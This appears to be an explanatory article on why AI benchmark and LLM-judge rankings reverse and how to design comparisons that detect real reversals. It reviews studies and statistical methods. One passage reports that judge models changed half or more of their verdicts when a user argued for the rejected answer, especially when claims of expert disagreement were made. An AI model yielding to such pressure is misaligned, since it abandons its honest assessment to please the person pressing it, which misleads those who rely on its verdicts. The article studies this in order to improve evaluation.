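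The original answer key omitted some true facts, so models that predicted them were marked wrong. The corrected key marks those predictions as correct, which helps models that predict many facts. It also adds a miss for each added fact that a model failed to predict. About 71% of the added facts spanned several sentences, so the correction had the most effect on the score on multi-sentence facts.

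The models were retrained copies, because the released versions of such systems scored 3.6 to 10 points below their published results when Lu and colleagues ran them. The result for these copies may therefore not hold for the original systems.

A second comparison in the audit had the opposite result. The model DREEAM led ATLOP by about 0.6 points under the original key, a statistical tie. Under the corrected key it trailed by 1.8 to 2.5 points in three training runs, and each interval excluded zero. When Lu and colleagues retrained both models on corrected data, DREEAM led again, by 0.48 points (interval 0.07 to 0.88). Rescoring old predictions compares existing models, so it can give a different ranking from retraining, which compares methods.

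### Where the flips fell

Across 21 pairs of models, the audit made 57 comparisons between two ways of scoring the same predictions. The models switched order in 13 of them. Ten of these reversals came from changing the confidence threshold, three from changing the answer key and none from changing the scoring function.

The ten threshold flips are close to a single finding, because they mostly reflect running a model at a setting it was not built for. A relation extractor gives each possible fact a confidence value and reports those above a threshold. The audit compared a fixed threshold of 0.5 with each system's own rule. Models like ATLOP learn their threshold during training, and forcing 0.5 on them lowered their F1 scores by 47 to 61 points. Of ten published papers that Lu and colleagues classified, seven used learned or adaptive thresholds and only one used a fixed threshold.

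Flips were less common on other tasks. A corrected key for TACRED, another relation extraction dataset, swapped 88 of the 990 pairs among 45 systems. Forty of those swaps involved margins of half a point or less, and the audit's rule for declaring ties flagged all 88. Stricter tests for computer programs lowered scores by up to 14 points but left three coding models in the same order. In translation, replacing BLEU, which measures word overlap, with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, swapped 10 of 120 pairs.

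### Rewording the judge's instructions

Open-ended answers have no key, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much the judge's prompt matters on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Six models answered each request once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded those same responses under each of 12 prompts. The prompts asked for either a claim-by-claim check or one overall judgment, with or without an expert persona for the judge, and each of these four combinations had three wordings.

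The table gives the share of responses that the judge called harmful under three of the 12 prompts.

| Model | Claim by claim, wording 2 | Claim by claim, wording 3 | Overall judgment, wording 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 21.1% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 18.7% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
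| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

Going from wording 2 to wording 3 raised DeepSeek's rate by 20 points and GPT-4.1's by only 2, yet no two models swapped places. The shifts imply an s of about 9.6 points, for which the normal model predicts four or five swaps among the 15 pairs. It fails here because it assumes that shifts are independent of starting scores. The stricter wording added most to the rates of the models that already looked least safe, which widened most of the gaps.

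Kendall's tau averaged 0.89 over all pairs of prompts, so two prompts disagreed, on average, about the order of fewer than one pair of models. In the published rates, only two pairs of models changed order. GLM-5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two prompts, by 1.8 and 0.2 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than Kimi K2.5 under one, by 0.6 points.

Zhang also reports much higher reversal rates, such as 83.6% for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 55.8% for GPT-4.1 and Kimi. Each rate is the share of random resamples of the 400 requests in which the pair's order differed between at least two of the 12 prompts. A close pair's order can change by chance under any of the 12 prompts, so the rates reflect both the prompt wording and the random choice of requests. On the original 400 requests, GPT-4.1 and Kimi tied under one prompt but never swapped order.

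DeepSeek's rank as the least safe model was stable, since its order relative to any other model changed in at most 1% of resamples. The evidence for MiniMax's rank as the safest is weaker, although Zhang describes it as equally stable. MiniMax was safest under 11 of the 12 prompts and tied with GPT-4.1 under the other, but the order of these two models changed in 51.5% of resamples.

Most of the disagreement concerned copyright. The harmful rate for the 100 copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. A benchmark that defined how much copied or paraphrased text counts as harmful would probably be much less sensitive to the choice of prompt.

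Using three judge models as well as different prompts lowered the average tau to 0.74. However, GLM-5 judged every prompt with wording 3, which was also the strictest wording when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the grading. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found a much wider range of results. A judge graded four models on 100 examples per task, using an original prompt and four paraphrases that human annotators had rated largely equivalent.

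| Task | Average Kendall's tau | Rank positions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat quality (DailyDialog) | 1.00 | 0% |
| Chat quality (Topical-Chat) | 0.83 | 10% |
| Chat quality (persona-based) | 0.80 | 10% |
| Summary quality (SummEval) | 0.64 | 40% |
| Correctness of answers (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 | 43.3% |

The ranking was least stable on the task with the clearest right answers, probably because four strong models answer short reading questions about equally well, so a few changed grades can reorder them. Less consistent grading doesn't explain the instability, since the judges' individual grades agreed better across prompt wordings on correctness than on general chat quality, with a kappa of 0.47 against 0.28. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect.) About 10% of grades changed even when the judges reran with the same prompt.

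*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) replaced its DeepSeek judge with GPT-5.1 and compared how the two judges ranked eight models. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.92 on Reddit tasks, where the judge mainly checked whether the model had cited the decisive evidence, and 0.62 on shopping tasks, where the judge had to weigh options such as a refund or a ban. Each correlation is based on 20 tasks and is the better of two attempts, so it is probably too high. Judges may agree more when the criteria are clear, but the ranking also depends on how far apart the models are.

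### Changed verdicts and changed winners

When a judge compares two answers, many changed verdicts only move a question into or out of a tie. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) counts these separately from verdicts that switch the winner. The study used 500 questions from the benchmark Arena-Hard, with fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged every pair of answers in both orders. Yorke also repeated each set of GPT-4.1 instructions unchanged as a placebo.

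| Change to the judge | Any change of outcome | Change of winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 21.2% | 2.0% |
| Description of a coding task added | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Accuracy placed above helpfulness | 26.9% | 5.1% |
| Verdict only, without reasoning | 41.6% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 38.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35.0% | 8.5% |

The coding description did not clearly change more winners than a rerun did. Placing accuracy first did, raising the share of changed winners by 3.3 percentage points after allowing for both setups' reruns. The verdict-only instructions changed the most outcomes, but three quarters of those changes were to a tie. The new judges changed the winner more often than any new instructions did, although Yorke ran each judge only once, several months before the main experiment.

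Yorke's overall score runs from 0 to 100, and 50 means the two models are level. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 53.5 under the default instructions and 49.4 under the verdict-only instructions, so the lead passed to o3-mini. The 4.1-point shift has an interval of 2.5 to 5.7, but the new lead is only 0.6 points, too small to establish with 500 questions. Yorke did not set out to study this reversal, but the result resembles the one for P3M in that the shift is clear and the new leader is uncertain.

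Changed verdicts tend to cancel out in the overall score. Between two default runs, the verdicts on 56 questions moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and those on 49 moved toward o3-mini. The remaining variation can still change a model's rank when scores are close. Several models scored within about two points of GPT-4.1 mini, so it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in three runs with the same setup.

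### Arguing with the judge

A judge that repeats its verdicts may still change them when someone argues for the other answer. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs, then continued the conversation. Of the 200 verdicts, 2 changed on a plain repeat and none changed when the researchers neutrally asked the judge to reconsider. When they argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% changed. The most effective argument, that outside experts disagreed, changed 74%.

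After the challenge, tau between the old and new rankings was 0.50, so about 7 of the 28 pairs of ranked entries swapped order, though the top entry stayed first. When so many verdicts change, some reordering is almost inevitable. If every verdict flips with probability f, a system that won a share w of its comparisons now wins f + (1 − 2f)w on average. At f = 0.49, a 20-point gap in win rates shrinks to 0.4 points, which chance can easily reverse.

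That test always pushed the judge away from its first verdict. In a fairer version, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to that verdict. The share of changed verdicts fell to 19.4%, and the judges moved toward the answer argued for no more than they did after a neutral request. The combined ranking of six models did not change, although the interval for tau ran from 0.60 to 1.00.

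Nobody argues with the judge in an ordinary benchmark, so these results have little bearing on published leaderboards. They matter more for systems in which judges debate or someone can ask for a second decision. Such a system should apply the same challenge to both answers.

### Choosing a safety benchmark

Two benchmarks for the same kind of harm usually differ in both their questions and their scoring. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated these two differences by pairing each of five harm benchmarks' prompt sets with all five scoring methods. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and every scoring method graded the same answers.

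The scoring methods differ widely in what they count as unsafe. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, JailbreakBench's method labeled about 12% of responses unsafe because it requires specific harmful details. StrongREJECT's method labeled about 45% unsafe, and ForbiddenQuestions' own method, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, labeled 97%. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the last method out of the rankings because it barely distinguished the models.

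Changing the scoring method moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 points versus 9.9. This was true for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. It doesn't show that scoring methods reorder models more than prompts do, since a stricter method may raise every model's rate by a similar amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

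Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest models in all 20 remaining combinations. Two models that developers had altered to stop them refusing requests stayed among the four least safe. Models fine-tuned for a particular field changed rank much more. One finance model's rank ranged over nine positions, and the ranks of a medical model and another finance model ranged over six.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. Their rankings correlated at 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but only 0.39 for hate and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. The last three categories contain many borderline cases. For example, one scoring method may rate a general explanation of how data breaches expose private information as acceptable, while another rates it as harmful. A claim that one model protects privacy better than another therefore needs support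 from more than one benchmark.

### Removing two votes

Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and ranks the systems by their estimated strengths. The model gives each system a strength θ and sets the probability that A beats B to 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB)).

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. Removing two of about 57,000 votes was enough. MIT News' *Study* (2026) reports that it took 83 of 2,575 votes, or about 3%, on MT-Bench, where experts compare answers to carefully written questions. The senior researcher, Tamara Broderick, told MIT News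 that some of the influential votes may have been misclicks or other mistakes.

These are worst cases, because the method picks the votes that support the leader. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that randomly chosen changes barely affected the ranking. Under a stricter test, which required the overtaking model's confidence interval to lie wholly above the other's, overtaking took about 13 times as many changes on average.

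The two-vote result therefore suggests that the models are nearly tied. In 1,000 comparisons between equally good models, each model's number of wins has a standard deviation of about 16. A lead that two votes can erase is well within that noise, and a confidence interval for the gap would normally show this.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it had expert raters and better questions. The size of the lead may matter as much, since they also found that sensitivity depends on the margin between models. WebDev Arena, which relies on users' votes, supports the explanation based on lead size. Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove 179 of its 10,501 votes (1.7%) to change the top model.

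### Why the middle of a ranking moves

The models that kept their places, such as DeepSeek on HarmBench and the altered models in the crossed study, were mostly at the ends of the rankings. Models at the ends are often unusual in some way that every reasonable scoring method detects. Those in the middle tend to have similar scores and can swap places with neighbors on both sides.

A first-ranked model can lose its lead when the second-ranked model is close behind. The top two models on Chatbot Arena were nearly tied, and in *Prompt Lottery*, changing the judge's wording changed which model ranked first on four of the five tasks.

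### What human labels can settle

Comparing judges with people can show which judge to use. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. One user had already voted on each comparison. The human votes showed a clear preference in 23 of the 33 pairs of systems that had enough data. The last column gives the number of those 23 pairs on which each judge also showed a clear preference, and how often that preference matched the human one.

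| Judge | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs in a different order, out of 36 | Clear conclusions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

For this kind of comparison, the human votes clearly rule out Luna as a judge. Checking whether the judges agreed would have been less conclusive. Haiku and Luna reached the same clear conclusion on only eight of the 23 pairs, and seven of those conclusions were right. A tester without human votes would see that the judges often failed to agree, but not which one was wrong. Collecting more verdicts would not have helped much either, since even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna failed to reproduce the human preference reliably on 16 of the 23 pairs.

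The human check can be fairly small. In resampling tests, 25 votes were enough to reliably give the right direction for 15 of the 23 pairs, 50 were enough for another seven, and 100 were enough for the last. Testers choosing between two judges need labels only for the cases where the judges disagree, because the other cases affect both judges' accuracy equally.

Labels can also settle some other choices. A reader can check whether a document states a disputed fact and correct the answer key if it is wrong. Testers can set each system's confidence threshold using labeled examples from outside the benchmark. This would avoid most of the flips in the audit by Lu and colleagues.

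They are less useful for choosing between paraphrases of a judge's prompt. In *Prompt Lottery*, the best wording's correlation with human scores was at most 0.02 higher than the original's. Averaging the judge's scores over all five wordings helped more, giving a correlation of about 0.54, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. Some of that gain may come simply from judging each answer five times.

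Human votes also can't order systems that people rate about equally, such as those in the ten pairs without a clear preference, and they represent only the people who voted. Haiku agreed with Arena users better than the larger Opus did, but this doesn't show that its verdicts were more accurate. Experts may have different preferences, although replacing crowdworkers with experts did not reorder the six models in MultiPref. A multilingual benchmark needs a check in each language, because the stricter of two judges in one language can be the more lenient in another.

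Even with plenty of labels, someone has to define what is being labeled. People can apply a rule about copyright or privacy only after someone decides whether a close paraphrase or a general explanation counts as harm. If different models rank higher under two reasonable rules, the tester has to choose the rule that fits the intended use or report both results.

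## Setting up a comparison that can detect a reversal

Testers can detect a reversal only if they measure the gap between the two systems precisely under both conditions. In many studies, the gap clearly shifts but it is uncertain which system now leads, or there are no reruns to show whether the shift is larger than normal variation between runs. Both problems come from the design of the test and are easiest to fix before the first run.

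### The steps in order

1. Choose the pair, the questions and the conditions before seeing any results. Write down the scoring rule, the number of runs and the treatment of crashes and unfinished answers. This prevents testers from trying many prompts and reporting the two that disagree. If two systems are equal and chance alone picks the leader each time, ten prompts will produce both leaders 99.8% of the time.

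2. Run both systems on the same questions in every condition, which statisticians call a crossed design. Pairing makes the standard error of each gap smaller, and reusing the questions in both conditions helps further. If A has a lasting advantage on certain questions, it has that advantage in both conditions, and it cancels when the testers subtract one gap from the other.

3. Run every combination more than once. Extra runs measure the randomness in the answers and also average it out. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B had the same safety label as the majority of 20 responses for only 92.5% of prompts. Testers should also alternate between systems and conditions and finish within a short period, because a commercial model can change while its name stays the same. Yorke ran all the instruction comparisons on one day with a dated version of GPT-4.1.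 The comparisons between judge models relied on runs from May and August under an undated name, so an update may explain some of the disagreement.

4. Write several versions of the prompt for each condition. If the intervention is "ask for short answers", any one wording is only an example of it. Reruns can't show how much the wording matters, because, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, repeating a fixed prompt measures only the randomness of the model's sampling. Testers can skip this step if they care about one exact prompt, such as the one a company already uses.

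5. Save every output, along with the model version, the full prompt, the time and the reason the model stopped writing. Testers can then rescore the outputs cheaply, whereas rerunning a model may become impossible. Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison of two Gemini versions when the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study.

### Why more questions stop helping

Suppose the testers use n_q questions, n_p prompt wordings, n_j judges and n_r runs of each combination. The variance of the measured gap, which is the square of its standard error, is then roughly

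Q/n_q + P/n_p + J/n_j + R/(n_q × n_p × n_r)

Q measures how much the gap varies from question to question, P from wording to wording, and J from judge to judge. R measures the randomness in individual answers, so it is divided by the total number of answers from each system. The formula leaves out some smaller sources of variation, such as a wording that favors A only on certain questions.

A wording that raises both scores equally adds nothing to P. The approach, called generalizability theory, comes from educational testing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying it to language models, separates variation that changes a ranking from variation that only moves all the scores up or down.

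In the 500-question example, the paired standard error at baseline was 1.97 points, so Q + R is 500 × 1.97², or about 1,940. Suppose Q and R are 970 each, and the gap varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, so P is 4. Software grades the answers, so J is zero.

| Questions | Wordings | Runs | Answers per system | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 2.81 points |
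| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.23 points |
| 500 | 1 | 4 | 2,000 | 2.53 points |
| 500 | 4 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.85 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 2.05 points |
| 500 | 20 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.50 points |

If the testers use only one wording, the standard error can't fall below 2 points, however many questions they add. Collecting the same 10,000 answers by trying 20 wordings on each of 500 questions reduces it to 1.50 points.

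The ordinary paired standard error ignores P, so it would be only 0.44 points for 10,000 questions, and a 1.4-point lead would appear to be more than three standard errors from zero. When P is included, as it must be to generalize to other prompts of this kind, the lead is only about 0.7 standard errors from zero.

Testers can estimate P from a pilot that asks the same questions in several wordings. The variance of the gap across wordings is P + R/(n_q × n_r). With 500 questions and one run, that is 4 + 1.94 = 5.94, so about a third of the variance that appears to come from wording would be rerun noise. The estimate is rough with few wordings. Even with ten, a 95% interval for the standard deviation across wordings runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value.

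*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also recommends a small pilot that varies everything likely to vary in real use. In its applications, one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance. The most common was the choice of judge, and extra reruns mattered much less.

### The limit set by a single judge

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 350,000 verdicts to measure how much of the variance came from the judge. Across four sets of questions, nine language-model judges each scored answers from at least 42 systems three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, the smallest detectable gap (1.96 standard errors) ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the question set. With unlimited questions and one judge, the smallest detectable gap would be 0.40 to 1.09 points. The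 median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points.

These limits depend on which judges a tester considers. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, and the results were better with only the six current models. The scoring method mattered even more. When judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each separately, they hardly differed in which systems they favored, and one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so testers who use this method need to show every pair in both orders.

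### A real case with agents

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this kind of analysis to scaffolds. Their main data were 29,923 agent runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. For each benchmark, they modeled the log-odds that an agent solves a task as a sum:

average + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold)

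The terms in brackets describe particular pairings, such as a model that does unusually well with one scaffold. The team estimated a separate variance for each term from the data.

From these variances they calculated the inter-scaffold reliability, the expected correlation between the models' results under two randomly chosen scaffolds with the same n tasks:

(M + TM/n) / (M + TM/n + MS + E/n)

M, TM, and MS are the variances of the model, task × model, and model × scaffold terms, and E is the variance of the leftover randomness. TM is in the numerator because both scaffolds use the same tasks, so a model that is good at those tasks scores higher under both.

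The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, changing the scaffold would reverse the order of about 45% of model pairs on Online-Mind2Web and 18% on CORE-Bench Hard. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks and CORE-Bench Hard has 45, so the number of tasks doesn't explain the difference.

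The estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% intervals run from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. Most models also did not run with every scaffold. On the programming benchmark USACO, only one of the 13 models ran with both scaffolds. A crossed design, in which a few models each run with every scaffold, would have shown much more clearly how scaffolds change the order.

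Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably each benchmark produces a model ranking that holds across scaffolds. This reliability is the share of the variance in measured results that comes from lasting differences between models, and it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.097, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153, because more tasks average out TM and E, but only more scaffolds shrink MS.

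For fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was much higher, between 0.935 and 0.994. These rankings are therefore far more trustworthy for a buyer choosing between finished agents than for someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

Like rank correlations, all of these figures rise when the group includes models that are far ahead or far behind. To compare two particular systems, testers should use the standard error of the gap instead.

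### The paired hierarchical bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. A hierarchical bootstrap does this at several levels, such as questions and then runs. Ayyagari used one to test whether ten models really differed from their neighbors in a ranking. The data for each judge included ten verdicts on every model's answer to each question. For a pair of neighboring models on Arena-Hard's 500 questions, the procedure is:

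1. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Use this same draw for both models, which keeps the comparison paired.
3. For each drawn question, pick one of the ten judge runs at random.
4. Recalculate both models' scores and record which is higher.
5. Repeat 20,000 times and count how often the higher-ranked model stays ahead.

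If the leading system stays ahead in fewer than 95% of the repetitions, Ayyagari calls the pair indistinguishable. Step 3 picks one run because an ordinary leaderboard judges each answer once. Averaging all ten runs, as an earlier version of the analysis did, hides most of the judge's inconsistency.

Ayyagari also varied the questions and the judge runs separately to see which mattered more. The table shows how many of the nine pairs were indistinguishable.

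| Benchmark and judge | Only questions vary | Only runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

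Between two and seven of the nine pairs are indistinguishable. Nearly all of them would remain so even if the judge were perfectly consistent, so these leaderboards need more questions rather than more judge runs. The analysis may understate the uncertainty because each model answered every question only once and the judge's instructions never changed.

To study a reversal, testers can include both conditions in the bootstrap. In each resample, they should use the same drawn questions for both systems and both conditions, pick one saved run for each combination of question, system and condition, and record the gap between the systems under each condition. If they used several wordings, they should resample those too. With few wordings, the bootstrap underestimates the variance between them, by about 25% when there are four.

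### Testing many prompts cheaply

Running 500 questions with each of 100 prompt templates takes 50,000 answers per system. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which collects only a small share of these answers and predicts the rest. Its simplest version models the log-odds of a correct answer as a number for the template minus a number for the question's difficulty. If a template does well on a few hard questions, PromptEval therefore predicts that it will also do well on easier ones.

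The method repeatedly takes the template with the fewest answers so far and collects its answer to the least-used question not yet paired with it. It then fits the model to the results, predicts the missing answers, and calculates a score for each template. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the spread of scores over 100 templates using about as many answers as two full runs with a single template. Estimating the median took the fewest answers, while estimating the best and worst scores took more.

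Maia Polo and colleagues also applied the method to the instructions for a judge. The ranking of four similar models changed under 36 of 100 judge prompts. They could estimate how the models' scores varied from about 2% of the possible verdicts.

To look for reversals, testers should run both systems on the same pairs of templates and questions, then calculate the gap between their scores for each template. The simple version of PromptEval assumes that a good template helps on every question, so it can miss one that helps only on, say, arithmetic.

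Another approach is to give each question its own randomly chosen wording. *Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) randomizes the worked examples, task description, format and answer labels this way. A prompt that happens to suit one model then no longer helps it on every question, because the random prompts help it on some questions and hurt it on others. In the 500-question example, spreading 20 wordings evenly over the questions reduces the standard error from 2.81 to 2.02 points without extra answers.

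Li and colleagues needed about 3 runs to reach a precision that took about 6.5 runs with the usual method. When they varied all four features, the risk of ranking the systems in the wrong order, averaged over possible true leads, fell by 12% to 32% on four benchmarks. However, randomizing the feature under study would average away the reversal, so testers should randomize only the other features. They should also give both systems the same wording on each question.

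Later methods choose questions as the results come in. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) surveys several that pick whichever question should most improve the current estimate. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes one that stops comparing two models once their order is clear. It used 2% of the questions, and 99% of its confident predictions were correct. Its full rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.75 with the true ones, so about one pair in eight was in the wrong order. The uncertain pairs tend to be the close ones, where reversals are most likely, so these methods suit a first screening better than a final comparison.

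### The same prompt or each system's best

Giving both systems the same prompts makes an intervention's effect easy to see, but a shared prompt may suit one system better. A company that plans to tune its prompt may care more about how each system performs after tuning.

The main difficulty is finding the best prompt. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested 20 prompts with three small models on random subsets of GSM8K and MMLU. On subsets of 200 questions, the prompt that won most often came first in only one to three of five. For Mistral on MMLU, a different prompt won on each of the five subsets. The full rankings were more consistent across subsets, because the bad prompts were consistently bad and only the good ones changed places.

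Choosing the best-scoring prompt inflates its score, just as choosing the top system does. If each prompt's measured score has 2 points of independent noise, the best of 20 equally good prompts looks about 3.7 points better than it is, and the best of five about 2.3 points. A system tested with 20 prompts therefore gains a lead of about 1.4 points over an equally good system tested with five. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a correction that adjusts both the score and its uncertainty. Testers can also avoid the inflation by choosing prompts on one set of questions and scoring them on another.

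For most comparisons, giving both systems the same prompts is the better default. If the intended use includes tuning prompts, testers can treat the tuning procedure as the condition and give both systems the same number of candidate prompts, the same questions for choosing among them and the same budget. Both systems are then treated equally even if the chosen prompts differ.

Testers with results for many prompts can compare systems at several percentiles instead of picking a single best prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th for users with little experience. The order of two systems may change between these points, which would be useful for a buyer to know.

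### Controls that catch false conclusions

| Control | False conclusion it catches |
|---|---|
| Plain rerun | The intervention reversed the lead, when reruns reverse it about as often |
| Placebo change | The content of the new prompt mattered, when any added text would have had the same effect |
| Rates of unreadable answers and refusals | A system became less capable, when the software couldn't read its answers or it refused more often |
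| Rescoring saved outputs | The answers changed in quality, when the grading method caused the shift |
| Answers gained and lost on each question | The intervention helped in general, when one kind of question caused the shift |

Each condition needs its own rerun because noise can differ between conditions. Yorke's verdict-only judge changed 5.6% of its outcomes on a rerun, compared with 21.2% for the default judge. Yorke subtracted the average of the two rates, 13.4%, from the 41.6% of outcomes that differed between the two setups, and attributed the remaining 28.2 points to the new instructions.

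Testers also need to check that the rerun happened. In Anand's experiment, the service that passed requests to the judges initially returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeated verdicts, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand discovered this by logging the identifier of every response.

#### Irrelevant text as a placebo

A new system prompt changes the length of the input as well as its content. To isolate the effect of the content, testers can add meaningless text of about the same length to the baseline. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions. They tested eight models on four benchmarks and collected 20 answers per question with the text and 20 without it.

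Most average scores moved by less than a point, but the models gained correct answers on some questions and lost them on others. These changes exceeded the noise floor, which the team estimated by resampling the answers given without the added text as if they came from two conditions. The affected questions mostly differed between models, and on MMLU-Pro the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00.

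In the published averages, 7 of the 112 model pairs (28 on each benchmark) changed order, five of them on GPQA. On that benchmark, the meaningless text raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score by 8.5 points and moved it from 6.6 points behind GPT-5.5 to 1.3 points ahead. GPQA's 198 questions are too few to confirm a lead that small, but a shift of nearly 8 points is large for a placebo. If a long new system prompt had produced the same result, testers might have credited its instructions.

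Placebos of 10 tokens were enough to change some answers, but for GPT-5.4 the correlation between their effects and those of 10,000-token placebos was only 0.08. A placebo should therefore match the real prompt in length, and testers should try several texts, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten.

#### Missing and unreadable answers

Testers should count unreadable answers, empty answers and refusals separately for each system and condition. If the new prompt makes 5% of B's answers unreadable and 70% of those are correct, B loses 3.5 points for a reason unrelated to its ability.

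Judges can cause the same problem. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the software failed to read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts but almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Gemini often repeated itself until it reached the output limit, probably because the test allowed it very little reasoning. In the main study, requiring a fixed output structure made at least 99.8% of every judge's verdicts readable.

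Leaving out unreadable answers doesn't solve the problem if they are concentrated on certain questions. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, 30 of 210 responses were missing because they were unreadable, including every response to two questions. Testers should report the score twice, once counting missing answers as failures and once using only the questions both systems completed.

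#### Rescoring and per-question results

Rescoring the saved outputs can show why a judge prefers one system, without generating new answers. On AlpacaEval, all three judges in Ayyagari's study ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. When Ayyagari kept only the questions on which each model's answer was close in length to the reference answer, two of the judges preferred Opus. Length therefore seems to explain at least part of Qwen's lead.

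For the last control, testers compare each system's answers before and after the change, question by question. In the 500-question example, the results might look like this:

| Comparison with the baseline | Gained | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain rerun | 25 | 23 | +2 |
| A, new system prompt | 40 | 24 | +16 |
| B, plain rerun | 23 | 26 | −3 |
| B, new system prompt | 56 | 24 | +32 |

Both systems lose about as many correct answers with the new prompt as on a rerun, so the prompt seems to do little harm. B's larger improvement comes from the 56 correct answers it gained, so the testers should read those first. If most of them are to arithmetic questions, the new prompt helps B with arithmetic, and the testers should check this on fresh arithmetic questions before making a broader claim.

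## Testing whether an observed reversal is real

Someone who reports that a new prompt "reversed the ranking" may mean that the measured order changed, that the prompt helped one system more than the other, or that the true order reversed. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Test | 500-question example |
|---|---|---|
| The measured order changed | The measured gaps have opposite signs | Yes: +1.4 and −1.8 points |
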